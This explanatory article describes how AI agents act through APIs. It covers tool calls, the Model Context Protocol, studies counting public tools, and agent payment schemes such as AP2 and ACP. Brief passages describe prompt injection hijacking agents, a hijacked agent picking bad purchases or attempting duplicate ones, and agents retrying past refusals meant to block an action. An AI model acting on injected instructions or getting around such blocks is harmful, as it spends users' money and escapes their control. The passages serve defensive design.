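# Real-world actions that AI agents can take through APIs

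## How a model's output becomes an action in the world

An AI agent is a language model set up to take several steps towards a goal by calling tools. The model only produces text, which ordinary programs read and act on to do things like look up a train or move money. Many of these programs work through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another in a fixed format, without a person clicking buttons. Banks, mail services and companies that rent out servers had APIs long before language models could use them.

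In engineering, an actuator is the motor or valve through which a control system moves something. The term can also cover any service or device through which software changes something outside itself, such as a payment service, a server console or a robot arm. A model with no actuator can still be useful, but someone else has to do the work. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model lists the steps and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

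### The tool call

A tool call takes over the user's part in turning a model's output into an action. The model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

A developer first describes each tool by giving it a name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it takes and their types. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's software inserts these descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The model therefore receives each tool as a short passage of text, and the quality of that text matters. OpenAI advises developers to check whether an intern could use the function correctly from the description alone.

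Once the model has the tool descriptions, its next output may be prose for the user or a call that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For a call, the surrounding program extracts the arguments, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or a limit stops it, and it is the main difference between an agent and a chatbot. Sometimes the loop runs on the developer's machines, where their code can inspect every call before carrying it out. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its servers, and several operations may finish before the developer's program receives anything.

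How well a model calls a tool depends partly on training. Anthropic publishes fixed formats for some common operations, such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a desktop, and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with them. It reports that the models use these formats more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema, but this only guarantees their form, so a valid request can still go to the wrong person.

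### A common socket

Without a shared standard, developers would have to write this connecting code again for every pairing of an AI application with a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, spares them most of that work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares it to a universal plug. The application that runs the model, such as Claude or a code editor, is called the host. It connects to MCP servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools. A component inside the host, called a client, handles the connection to each server.

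The client mainly sends two messages, "tools/list" to learn which tools a server offers and "tools/call" to use one of them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host combines the lists from all its servers into one for the model. A server can notify clients when its list changes. The project's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its release notes of July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

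### One email from start to finish

Google runs an MCP server for Gmail, and sending a message through it shows every stage. The user first signs in to Google and consents to the access that the host requests. In return, the host receives a token, which is a credential (a key, token or login that proves to a service that a caller may act). According to Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, the server then applies the same permissions to the agent as to the user.

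Suppose the user types that Dana should know Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock. The register includes a tool named "send_message". The model's output selects it and supplies the arguments, and the client puts the request into MCP's format. The version below simplifies the argument names and omits some routine metadata:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
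  "params": {
    "name": "send_message",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@example.com",
      "subject": "Thursday's meeting",
      "body": "The meeting has moved to 3 pm."
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the message format, and the "id" lets the client match the answer to the request. The rest specifies which tool to call and with which arguments. The JSON doesn't contain the credential. In the sample request in Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the token travels in a separate header, and the host's software attaches it. The model can therefore write a working call without having the token in its text, but the same JSON sends nothing without a valid token.

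Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must then validate the call's inputs and control access. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that the host application show the user the call and let a person refuse it. For sensitive actions such as sending mail, Google's Gmail server can respond to the call by requesting the user's approval. The host displays a form, and if the user accepts, the client resubmits the call with the answer attached.

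Gmail then sends the message, and the server returns text or structured data with a flag that marks success or failure. The host passes this result to the model, which writes something like "I've let Dana know." The model cannot see Dana's inbox, so that sentence is based entirely on the result. If the server wrongly reported success, the model would most likely repeat the error.

Failures also come back as text, which the specification treats as information the model can use to try again. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. A departure date in the past produces an execution error with an explanation, so the model can correct the date and call again. An agent can therefore often get past a first refusal without the user's help. This is useful when a typing mistake caused the refusal, but can be a problem when someone intended to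 block the action.

MCP has kept no session between requests since its July 2026 revision, so longer tasks need another way to link their calls. For example, a server that manages a shopping basket returns an identifier when it creates the basket, and the model must write that identifier into every later call so that the server can connect the calls to the same purchase.

### Tools that read, tools that analyse, tools that change things

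Sending an email and searching for one are both tool calls, but their consequences differ considerably. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* offers the most widely usable classification of tools, sorting them by what they enable a model to do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts.

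| Purpose | Types of tool, with examples |
|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors: internal databases, internet search, voice, the physical world |
| Reasoning | Planning: splitting up a task. Analysis: calculators, simulations. Resource management: memory |
| Action | Authentication: logins, wallets. Computer use: websites, desktop programs. Running code. Software extensions: calendars, social media. Physical extensions: robot arms, laboratory tools. Human interaction: phone calls. Interaction with other agents |

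The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the table suggests. Creating an email draft counts as an action because it changes the user's mailbox, though nobody else receives anything. A search counts as perception, but the search terms leave the host and could contain private information. The MCP specification advises hosts to show users a tool's inputs partly for this reason. People can still apply the categories fairly consistently. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the full study behind the UK institute's summary, used a language model to label 177,436 public MCP tools as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen human experts, who each checked 100 tools, agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time. By those labels, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026.

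CAISI also classifies tools by their permissions and environment. A tool may have read-only access, limited write access, or unrestricted write access, and its environment may be trusted or untrusted. An agent that searches the open web and writes a report has read-only access in an untrusted environment, while an agent that controls a whole computer has unrestricted write access in an untrusted environment. This classification is more useful than the first for judging danger, because text from strangers can contain instructions that hijack an agent, and the hijacker can then use whatever the agent can write to.

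### One interface or a whole computer

Tools also differ in breadth. A narrow tool works in a constrained environment, typically one service behind one API. Stein's example of a narrow action tool is one that sends cryptocurrency through the exchange Coinbase. A general-purpose tool gives the model access to an unrestricted environment, such as a web browser, a whole computer, or an interpreter that runs any code the model writes. Stein's example is Desktop Commander, which operates a computer.

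If an agent has only narrow tools, a list of them comes close to describing what it can do. The list becomes nearly useless once the agent has a general-purpose tool such as a browser, which can reach every website that a person can use, including those whose owners never offered an API. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's Google login, or through code execution with the right API tokens. Removing the Drive tool blocks only the first route. The other two require credentials, so an agent's reach depends on both its tools and its credentials.

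The difference between narrow and general tools matters for anyone setting rules. As Stein argues, a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear use and a clear risk, whereas a browser can download a necessary file or malware through the same function. The breadth label is less reliable than the perception, reasoning and action labels. Six experts agreed with the language model's judgement of breadth 72% of the time, probably in part because breadth comes in degrees. For example, a code interpreter without access to the internet or files is nominally general but quite limited in practice.

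### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

People often speak of agents as more or less powerful, as though on a single scale. Stein, drawing on earlier work, separates three properties.

An agent's autonomy is how far it proceeds without outside direction or control, and it depends on how the agent is configured. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, while a user can set a coding agent such as Claude Code to take many steps from one prompt or to skip its permission checks.

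Goal complexity is the ability to pursue a high-level objective over a long period by breaking it into parts and adapting the plan. It depends most on the underlying model and its memory. Stein contrasts customer service agents built on the older GPT-4, which typically handle simple requests one at a time, with research agents built on early 2026 models, which keep track of a long project.

An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools allow it to take. An agent that can pay any invoice, but only after a person approves it, has a consequential action space and little autonomy. An agent that spends two days reading scientific papers unsupervised, and can otherwise only write a summary, has a lot of autonomy but an inconsequential action space.

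The separation is useful but imperfect. Stein holds that goal complexity does not depend on tools, but CAISI's taxonomy includes memory among the tools, and long projects need memory. The properties also reinforce one another. An agent that can write and run code can build new tools, so a capable model with a code interpreter may enlarge its own action space.

### What a new tool changes

Of the three, only the action space can grow overnight. In *New* (2026), Google announced the public preview of its Gmail server on 1 May 2026, with abilities that included drafting and searching. An earlier version of Google's *MCP Reference* for that server lists ten tools, which an agent could use to find messages, label them and create drafts, but none sent mail. Google's current guide lists thirty, including "send_message", "reply" and "forward". Any recent model could have written an email and explained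 how to send it with either set of tools, but an agent can send it through this server only with the second set, and the change required no retraining.

Developers outside the company that trained a model can also add tools to it. Stein records that an independent developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI did not build calendar tools into their own products until April and August 2025. A tool cannot make up for a missing skill, so a model that does not understand a laboratory protocol will not run a good experiment just because it is connected to a laboratory. But a model that already has the skill for a task may lack only the tool.

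An agent can do more in the world when it has more tools to call, even if its underlying model knows nothing new. How much more it can do, and what still limits it, depends on the kind of system it acts through. The five kinds that now matter most are payments, cloud infrastructure, communications, laboratories and physical devices. They differ in how much harm a mistaken call can do and in whether anyone can reverse it. A user can remove a wrong label from an email in a second, but a cryptocurrency transfer to the wrong address usually can't be recovered.

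## How many actions are callable, and how fast the number grows

Developers can publish a tool without registering it anywhere, so nobody has a complete list of what agents can call. Stein's study, which the UK AI Security Institute released in March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to count public tools and estimate which ones people use. It found that the number of public MCP tools rose from about 4,888 to about 177,000 between January 2025 and February 2026. Over roughly the same period, downloads shifted from tools that read towards tools that act. Both trends are probably real, but their measured size depends a lot on how the counting is done.

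### Counting and labelling

Stein found 73,338 possible MCP servers on GitHub, where programmers share code, and in Smithery, a public directory of MCP servers. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. Stein then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the remaining projects' documentation, reject any that weren't MCP servers, and list the tools in the rest. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Stein did not run the servers, so the count includes any tool described in the documentation, even if its code no longer works.

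The early figures are also inexact because Stein dates each tool by its server's creation date and collected each server's tool list only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. If a server created in January 2025 gained ten tools that summer, all ten appear in the January count, but if its author deleted it that spring, none of its tools are counted. The first error raises the early figures and the second lowers them, and neither seems large enough to explain a 36-fold rise.

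The same model labelled the tools by purpose and breadth, and matched each one to a kind of work in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group within that field, and finally one of the database's 18,796 tasks. Human raters sorted samples without seeing the model's answers. Their choice of broad field matched the model's for 74% of tools, but the finer matches were less reliable.

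Raw agreement can overstate how reliable a label is, because two raters who guess will sometimes agree by chance. Stein therefore also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.7 for the split into perception, reasoning and action, but only 0.3 for breadth, so Stein's results on action tools deserve more trust than those on general-purpose tools.

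### Downloads as a stand-in for use

A published tool may have no users. To estimate use, Stein looked the servers up on NPM and PyPI, the main download services for JavaScript and Python software, and found 3,854 of them, with 42,498 tools in total. These services record installs but not which tools an agent later called, so Stein counts each install of a server as one use of every tool on it.

Suppose one server offers 20 tools for operating a browser and another offers a single tool that runs any command. Installing each server once counts as 20 uses of the first and one use of the second, even if the agent then runs 500 commands and never opens a web page.

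Install counts also measure use unevenly. A coding agent that starts on a new virtual machine each day may download the same server every time, while a person who adds a ready-made connector on Claude's website downloads nothing. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

With those limits, Stein's main results are:

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
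| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers able to execute payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers written with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

### The shift towards action

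Action tools make up 65% of downloads but only 36% of published tools. About half of published tools still only read data. At first, the rise in action downloads came mainly from tools for particular programs and services. Later, most of it came from servers that control a browser, such as Microsoft's Playwright, or a whole computer.

A few servers dominate these figures, with 13 accounting for 79% of NPM downloads and another 13 for 43% of PyPI downloads. Stein acknowledges that mislabeling a few popular servers could distort the results. The counting method adds to this, since each install of a server counts all of its action tools, so a popular browser server with many of them has a large effect. A few browser servers could therefore account for much of the rise from 27% to 65%.

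The shift still matters, because one browser server can let an agent take more kinds of action than a thousand narrow tools can. General-purpose servers are the most popular way for agents to act, and they have the fewest built-in limits. About 94% of general-purpose downloads were of servers that can act, while 95% of perception downloads were of tools confined to one service or data source.

Registered companies' own servers show the same shift, so hobbyists' experiments can't explain the trend. These servers account for only 8,469 of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads over the whole period, and action tools' share of their downloads rose from 21% to 71%.

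Most of this activity is software work. Tools for building and running computer systems account for 67% of published tools, and servers that mainly host such tools account for 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. Download counts somewhat exaggerate software's lead, since programmers are the people who install packages by hand. Stein puts the share of software and other IT tools at 80% on Smithery, whose counts include servers that run remotely.

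### Judging the stakes

To separate actions like renaming a file from actions like selling a client's shares, Stein used a survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation and money. The answers give each occupation a score from 0 to 100, and each tool takes the score of the occupation whose work it supports. Stein treats scores below 50 as low stakes and scores above 75 as high.

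Most action tools fall in the middle, in occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance is an exception, as Stein found that accountants, financial managers and financial services agents, all in the high band, have more action tools than a curve fitted across occupations predicts. But the curve explains about 3% of the variation between occupations, so a departure from it means little by itself, and the number of financial tools is more informative.

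The scores also describe jobs, so they can be a poor guide to a particular action. A tool that processes medical images may get a doctor's high score even though it can't prescribe anything. A tool that runs commands on a server gets a systems administrator's middling score, but the wrong command can delete a company's live database.

Finance probably stands out because so much of it was already software. An agent needs only a private key, the secret number that authorises transfers, to send cryptocurrency, whereas prescribing drugs requires the cooperation of a licensed doctor and a pharmacy. Stein graded servers by how independently they can make payments. The grades range from reading payment records, to creating a payment link and paying via a company such as Stripe, to moving the money directly. One server in the top grade, for the blockchain Base, holds the wallet's key, so an agent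 can send tokens without anyone else's approval.

The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold, from 47 to 1,578, nearly the same growth as in public tools as a whole. The absolute number may matter more to a regulator, and the institute developed its monitoring partly in collaboration with the Bank of England. Public tools can give early notice of what is coming. A server for a Coinbase wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and became official in April, some months before Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website. The number of servers does not show how much money agents move; that would require payment records.

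Other high-stakes servers are for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. But few tools are for physical work. Only 664 of the tools, about 0.4%, serve industrial and agricultural processes, and that count includes planning and monitoring software as well as software that moves machines.

### Tools that agents write

Agents now help write many of the tools that other agents use. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its project's first month contained any trace of a coding agent, such as a co-author line added by the agent, a settings file for it, or a mention of its name. Overall, 28% of servers were AI-assisted, and Claude Code was involved in 69% of those. Among new servers, the AI-assisted share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

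Stein's method probably misses many projects written with AI. In a check on 197 projects, detection software judged that AI had written the documentation of 85, and Stein's method flagged only 24 of these. It also flagged 31 that the software had not, partly because a person can write the documentation for code that an agent wrote. The starting figure may be especially low, because developers who pasted code from a chat window in early 2025 left no trace, whereas coding agents often sign what they write. Better labelling may therefore explain some of the rise, though it is unlikely to explain most of it.

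If agents can write a server in an afternoon, the supply of programmers no longer limits the number of tools. But AI help may not have caused most of the growth, since people might have written many of these servers anyway. Stein also notes that agents that can write a reliable tool whenever they need one have no reason to publish it. The public count could then level off while the number of actions agents can take kept growing.

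Because tools are easy to write, many of them duplicate others. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) sorted 953,172 tools by what they do and found 58,915 distinct capabilities, or about 16 tools for each. Sending an email through Gmail, for example, is one capability offered by 18 tools. Roughly three-quarters of the tools have at least 20 near-equivalents, while a quarter of the capabilities are offered by only one tool. The sorting isn't perfect, since about 15% of the pairs that a language model checked were not true substitutes. Even so, public tools probably let agents do tens of thousands of different things.

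### Later counts

Stein's data end in February 2026. Several teams have since made their own counts, which differ more than tenfold because each team searched different places and kept different things. Tang and colleagues collected listings from 17 marketplaces and read the source code. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, combined directories, package registries and code searches, and kept every candidate. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security study, used a much smaller set. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, and Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, covered only the official MCP registry.

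| Count | Data from | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February 2026 | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | 78,302 candidates | 284,845 records, some of them duplicates |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | 21,643 | The registry does not list tools |
| Afsar | 22 August 2026 | 24,135 | The registry does not list tools |
| Tang and colleagues | Published October 2026 | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |
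| *Agent Smith in Action* | Published November 2026 | 10,121 | 90,200 |

The counts of 177,436 tools and, eight months later, 1.3 million come from different methods, so the difference between them does not measure growth. Tang and colleagues drew on far more marketplaces and found tools in the code that the documentation may never mention. Studies that report both tool and server counts found averages of about 9 to 14 tools per server, so most of the disagreement comes from which servers each team included.

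The two largest tool counts also differ on what the tools are for. Tang and colleagues put software development at 15% of tools, while Stein's study puts software and IT at 67%. Much of the gap arises because Stein's category covers nearly all work on computer systems, while Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data, security, the web and artificial intelligence. Tang and colleagues' claim that MCP has outgrown software development may well be true, but these two percentages can't establish it.

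Afsar's two counts of the official registry are the clearest evidence of growth after February 2026 because they used the same method. The registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July to 24,135 on 22 August, or about 195 a day. Some of the added servers may be older ones that had only just been registered.

Downloads of MCP's software kits have also grown, reaching nearly half a billion a month by July 2026, up from over 97 million in Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*. But one busy automated build system can download a kit thousands of times. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites an estimate of 67 million downloads of local servers in April 2026, which is hard to compare with Stein's 14 million for February because the two figures come from different methods.

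### How many of the listed tools work

Afsar took a random sample of 400 locally run, NPM-distributed servers from the official registry and tried once to start each, without credentials or repairs. Of these, 48.8% responded properly and 37.5% failed to start properly. Another 13.3% required credentials, as expected for servers that access private accounts. A second attempt might have started a few more. Still, in any count based on listings or documentation, a large share of the tools probably need further work before an agent can call them.

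Servers on the open internet come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of over 21,000 MCP-related addresses online in May 2026. Its own scans confirmed 464 live servers on one day in July and did not find 193 of them three days later.

Other servers stay in the registry but change. Kraishan found that about half of the servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertise, and that 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. The registry holds no tool definitions, so an owner can add an action to a server without any change appearing in the registry.

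While these errors inflate the counts, others make them too low. The counts miss tools that companies build for their own staff and never publish. Hosted servers run on the provider's machines and need no download, so Stein's measure of use leaves them out. Tang and colleagues also exclude servers that are available only in hosted form. Between Afsar's two readings of the registry, the share of these hosted-only servers rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, overtaking the share that users install. Claude's directory already had over 75 connectors when Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation, and people can use them without adding any downloads to Stein's data.

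### What agents actually call

Records of actual calls are rarer than lists of tools, and most public ones come from programming. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 entries connecting an agent to a server in the settings of public projects, but these entries show only that someone set up the connection.

Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected the logs of coding agents that work on GitHub's own machines. Between May 2025 and September 2026, these agents made 28.5 million tool calls in popular public projects, about 46 per session. File operations, such as viewing and editing, made up 39.9% of the calls, and use of the shell, where an agent types commands to the computer, made up another 37.4%. Operations on GitHub itself, such as posting a comment, made up 3.8%. File and shell tools together made up more than three-quarters of the calls, but a census of MCP servers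 can miss them because coding agents usually have both built in.

Use can fall while supply rises. In the same logs, sessions peaked at about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September, while the official registry was growing fast. The logs cover only one platform, and its users may have moved to another.

Calls through Anthropic's public API are more varied, but about half still concern software engineering, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*. Customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each account for a few percent, though even a small share can matter when one call moves a large sum of money.

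The popularity of general tools also makes future counts harder to interpret. More than ten million of the calls that Richards and colleagues collected went through the shell, and as with a browser, the tool's name does not show what the agent did. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", which are written instructions for doing a particular job with general tools, because these at least name the job.

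## Buying from shops with cards and signed permissions

When someone buys shoes online with a card, the shop and the bank treat the click on "buy" as evidence that the cardholder wants those shoes at that price. If an agent clicks instead, they know that some program is trying to pay, but not who authorised it, what it may buy or how much it may spend. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds the question of who is accountable if the purchase turns out wrong, since it could be the user, the agent's developer, the shop or the bank.

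Many purchases fail before those questions arise. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), to which Anthropic donated MCP, describes a user who has to step in whenever her agent orders groceries or school supplies, because shops have spent years building websites that block bots. Several groups of companies have published protocols for agents' purchases, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers the question of authority in the most detail.

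### Shoes for less than $100

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing its payment specifications.

The central idea is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Signing requires a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. An unofficial guide to AP2 still uses the original names, which were intent, cart and payment mandates. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only checkout and payment mandates, each of which can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, much as the intent mandate did. A closed mandate approves a specific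 basket or payment, so the closed checkout mandate roughly replaces the cart mandate.

In one of AP2's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Before the user leaves, the agent repeats back its interpretation of the request. A separate program, the "trusted surface", then shows the user the conditions and asks for confirmation, for example with a fingerprint. This program must be ordinary code with no language model, which makes it harder for a confused agent to obtain a signature on something the user never saw.

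The user's key then signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoes, the quantity and the shops that may sell them. The payment mandate limits the money, and its conditions look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 9999
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "shop_1", "name": "Example Shoes" }]
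    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash-of-open-checkout-mandate"
    }
  ]
}
```

The maximum is in cents. The last condition contains a hash, a short code computed from a document. If anyone alters the document, its hash changes. Here the hash ties the permission to pay to the permission to buy these shoes. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

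Suppose the shop cuts the price to $90, and 8% tax brings the total to $97.20. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout that lists the items and the total. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate for that basket and a closed payment mandate for $97.20. It sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet, which compares them with the user's limits and issues a payment token. The agent then gives the shop this token and the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the basket is the one it signed and that the user allowed those shoes, then asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor then each send back a signed receipt.

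| Record | Who signs it | Who checks it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The user | The shop | Which items and shops the user allowed |
| Open payment mandate | The user | The wallet, card network and payment processor | How much the agent may pay, and to whom |
| Checkout | The shop | The agent's software | What the shop offered, and at what total |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | The shop | That the agent approved this basket |
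| Closed payment mandate | The agent | The wallet, card network and payment processor | That the agent approved this payment for this basket |

The shop does not need to see the $100 limit unless it processes its own payments. Withholding it protects the user, since a shop that knew the limit would have a reason to charge $99.

A user who is present at the end of the purchase sees the final basket and signs the closed mandates directly, without needing open ones. In this case, according to AP2's specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job. Mandates are therefore most useful when the user is away.

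### When the price changes

The limit in the payment mandate applies to the whole payment, including tax and delivery. If the shoes cost $95, the same 8% tax makes the total $102.60, and the purchase fails even though the price is below the $100 limit. The user may not have wanted that, which is one reason for the agent to repeat the request back before anyone signs.

Suppose the price rises from $90 to $92 after the agent has signed. The closed mandate contains the hash of the old checkout, which no longer matches the shop's current one, so the shop must reject the mandate and return a receipt with an error. The agent can then ask for a new checkout and sign again. The new total of $99.36 is within the limit, so the agent doesn't have to contact the user.

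If the price rises to $95, the wallet must refuse to issue a payment token. The shop or the wallet can also return an "unresolved_constraint" error, which brings the user back to review the actual basket. If the user accepts $102.60, the user, rather than the agent, signs the closed mandates.

Waiting for a low price also leaves more time for a mandate to be misused. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the ones in its examples last an hour. If an agent waits three weeks for a sale, its mandate has to stay valid for all three weeks.

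### What a mandate cannot prevent

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which text written by a stranger hijacks an agent. So they treat every model as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate to limit the damage. If the user has approved any of ten pairs of shoes, a hijacked agent could pick the worst pair, but it couldn't buy a television.

Duplicate purchases are harder to rule out. An agent could try to use one open mandate to buy two baskets that each meet the mandate's conditions. AP2 requires the agent to wait for a receipt rejecting the first attempt before it signs another, but a hijacked agent might not follow that rule. Wallets, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, though the specification does not require them to.

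How well a mandate proves the user's consent also depends on who signed it. AP2 lets the company that runs the agent sign in place of the user, if the other parties trust that company. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which explains how shops handle these mandates, says that the shop then trusts the company's signature to imply the user's consent. The record then shows what the company reported about the user's wishes. A signature made with a credential from the user's bank is better evidence, because the company can't produce it alone.

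The specification is still new and has inconsistencies. It defines the payment limit in whole cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50, and its instructions on choosing a signature method contradict each other. Mistakes in commercial systems matter more, and AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities on three agent shopping platforms. The attacks exploited weak verification in the payment process, so they worked regardless of which model the agent used.

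### A token for one shop and one amount

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025 so that people could buy things inside ChatGPT. Its main safeguard is a payment token that works only within narrow limits. According to Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the agent's platform submits the card details together with an "allowance", which specifies one shop, one checkout session, a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. The only permitted pattern of use is a single payment. For the $97.20 shoes, the allowance might read:

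```json
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 9720,
  "currency": "usd",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_123",
  "merchant_id": "shop_1",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
}
```

Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent sets the token's maximum to match the purchase total and can revoke the token until the shop uses it. The shop sees details such as the card's brand and last four digits, but never the full number. These limits make a stolen token much less useful to a thief than a stolen card.

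The token restricts what the shop can charge but doesn't include a signed statement of what the user wanted. If the agent misunderstands and chooses the wrong $90 shoes, the payment will still go through. An AP2 mandate could catch that mistake if it names the right shoes.

Payment companies that support ACP can also skip some usual checks. Worldpay, a payment processor, offers its ACP tokens only for guest card payments and without 3DS, the step in which a bank may ask the cardholder to confirm a payment.

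### How the schemes fit together

Google and several large retailers launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026, and it now lists Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among its developers. It covers much more of the purchase, from searching a shop's catalogue to tracking the delivery and recording a refund. A shop publishes a file at a standard address that describes what its systems can do. The agent's platform publishes a similar file, and the two sides use the features they have in common. Shops can add AP2 to UCP as an extension, and once both sides have agreed to use it, neither may go back to an unprotected checkout.

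Visa and Mastercard work mainly on the payment. Under Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, an agent receives a substitute for the card number, limited to what the customer has authorised. Unlike ACP's token, this substitute can work at more than one shop. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes Stripe describing tokens that agents can use with any seller that accepts agentic payments from the two networks. But each network has its own version, and AAIF notes that no open standard covers this part yet.

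Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a companion to AP2, so that shops and banks can independently check that a user approved a purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent identify itself to an ordinary website and indicate whether it is browsing or trying to pay.

| Part of the purchase | Schemes | What they do for the shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with the shop | UCP, ACP | Let the agent find the shoes and, in most cases, fill a basket |
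| Entering an ordinary website | Trusted Agent Protocol | Helps the shop distinguish the agent from an unknown bot |
| Proving what the user allowed | AP2, Verifiable Intent | Record the choice of shoes and the $100 limit |
| Paying by card | ACP tokens, Visa's and Mastercard's tokens | Let the shop charge the card without giving the agent unlimited use of it |

One purchase could use UCP for the basket, AP2 for the permission and a Mastercard token for the payment. Programs that buy digital services from each other often use protocols such as x402 instead of cards.

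An agent can also buy from a shop that has adopted none of these schemes. Amazon's Buy For Me, in testing since April 2025, uses an agent to buy from another shop's website with the customer's usual address and card. According to the research firm Forrester, the service provoked a backlash from merchants.

### The end of Instant Checkout

ChatGPT's Instant Checkout was the best-known attempt to sell goods inside a chatbot. OpenAI launched it in the US in September 2025, with Etsy and Shopify as partners, and news of its withdrawal came in early March 2026. OpenAI explained in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version lacked the flexibility it wanted to offer, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products. ACP now serves mainly to bring shops' product listings into ChatGPT.

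Merchants wanted more control. According to Forrester, Gap's technology chief told CNBC that UCP gave shops more say over the shopping experience than ACP did. But Instant Checkout also had few sellers and buyers. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president said in early March that about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. Forrester found that US consumers' use of Instant Checkout stayed low from its launch to its end.

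Walmart's results suggest that the checkout itself put some buyers off. Walmart said that shoppers bought the products it sold inside ChatGPT at a third of the rate of those that required a click through to its website. This was not a controlled test, because the two groups contained different products. Walmart then put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. In a pilot, Sparky's users reportedly bought at about 70% of the rate of people who went straight to Walmart's website. Shoppers may be willing to buy within a chat if they can use their account and basket from the shop there.

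Instant Checkout is weaker evidence of whether people will let agents buy for them, because the agent only found the product. Users still confirmed the shipping details and paid inside the app, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

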